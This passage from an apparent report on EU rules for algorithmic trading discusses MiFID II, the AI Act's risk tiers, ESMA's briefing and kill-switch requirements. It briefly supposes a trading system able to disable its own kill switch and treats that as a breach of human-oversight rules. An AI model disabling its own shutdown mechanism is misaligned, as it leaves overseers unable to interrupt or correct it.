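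Azzutti also objects that MiFID II applies the same requirements to every trading algorithm, whatever its AI method or level of risk, and suggests bringing the AI Act's risk-based approach into trading rules. Part of that approach would fit poorly, because the Act allows some remaining risk in a high-risk system, while the law prohibits all market manipulation.

The classification could change, because the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. When ESMA published the briefing, it said that it might update the document as markets and technology develop (ESMA, 2026). If trading were added to the list, a system that could disable its own kill switch would probably breach Article 14, since people could no longer count on being able to interrupt it. Such a system would already be hard to reconcile with the kill-switch rule in RTS 6.
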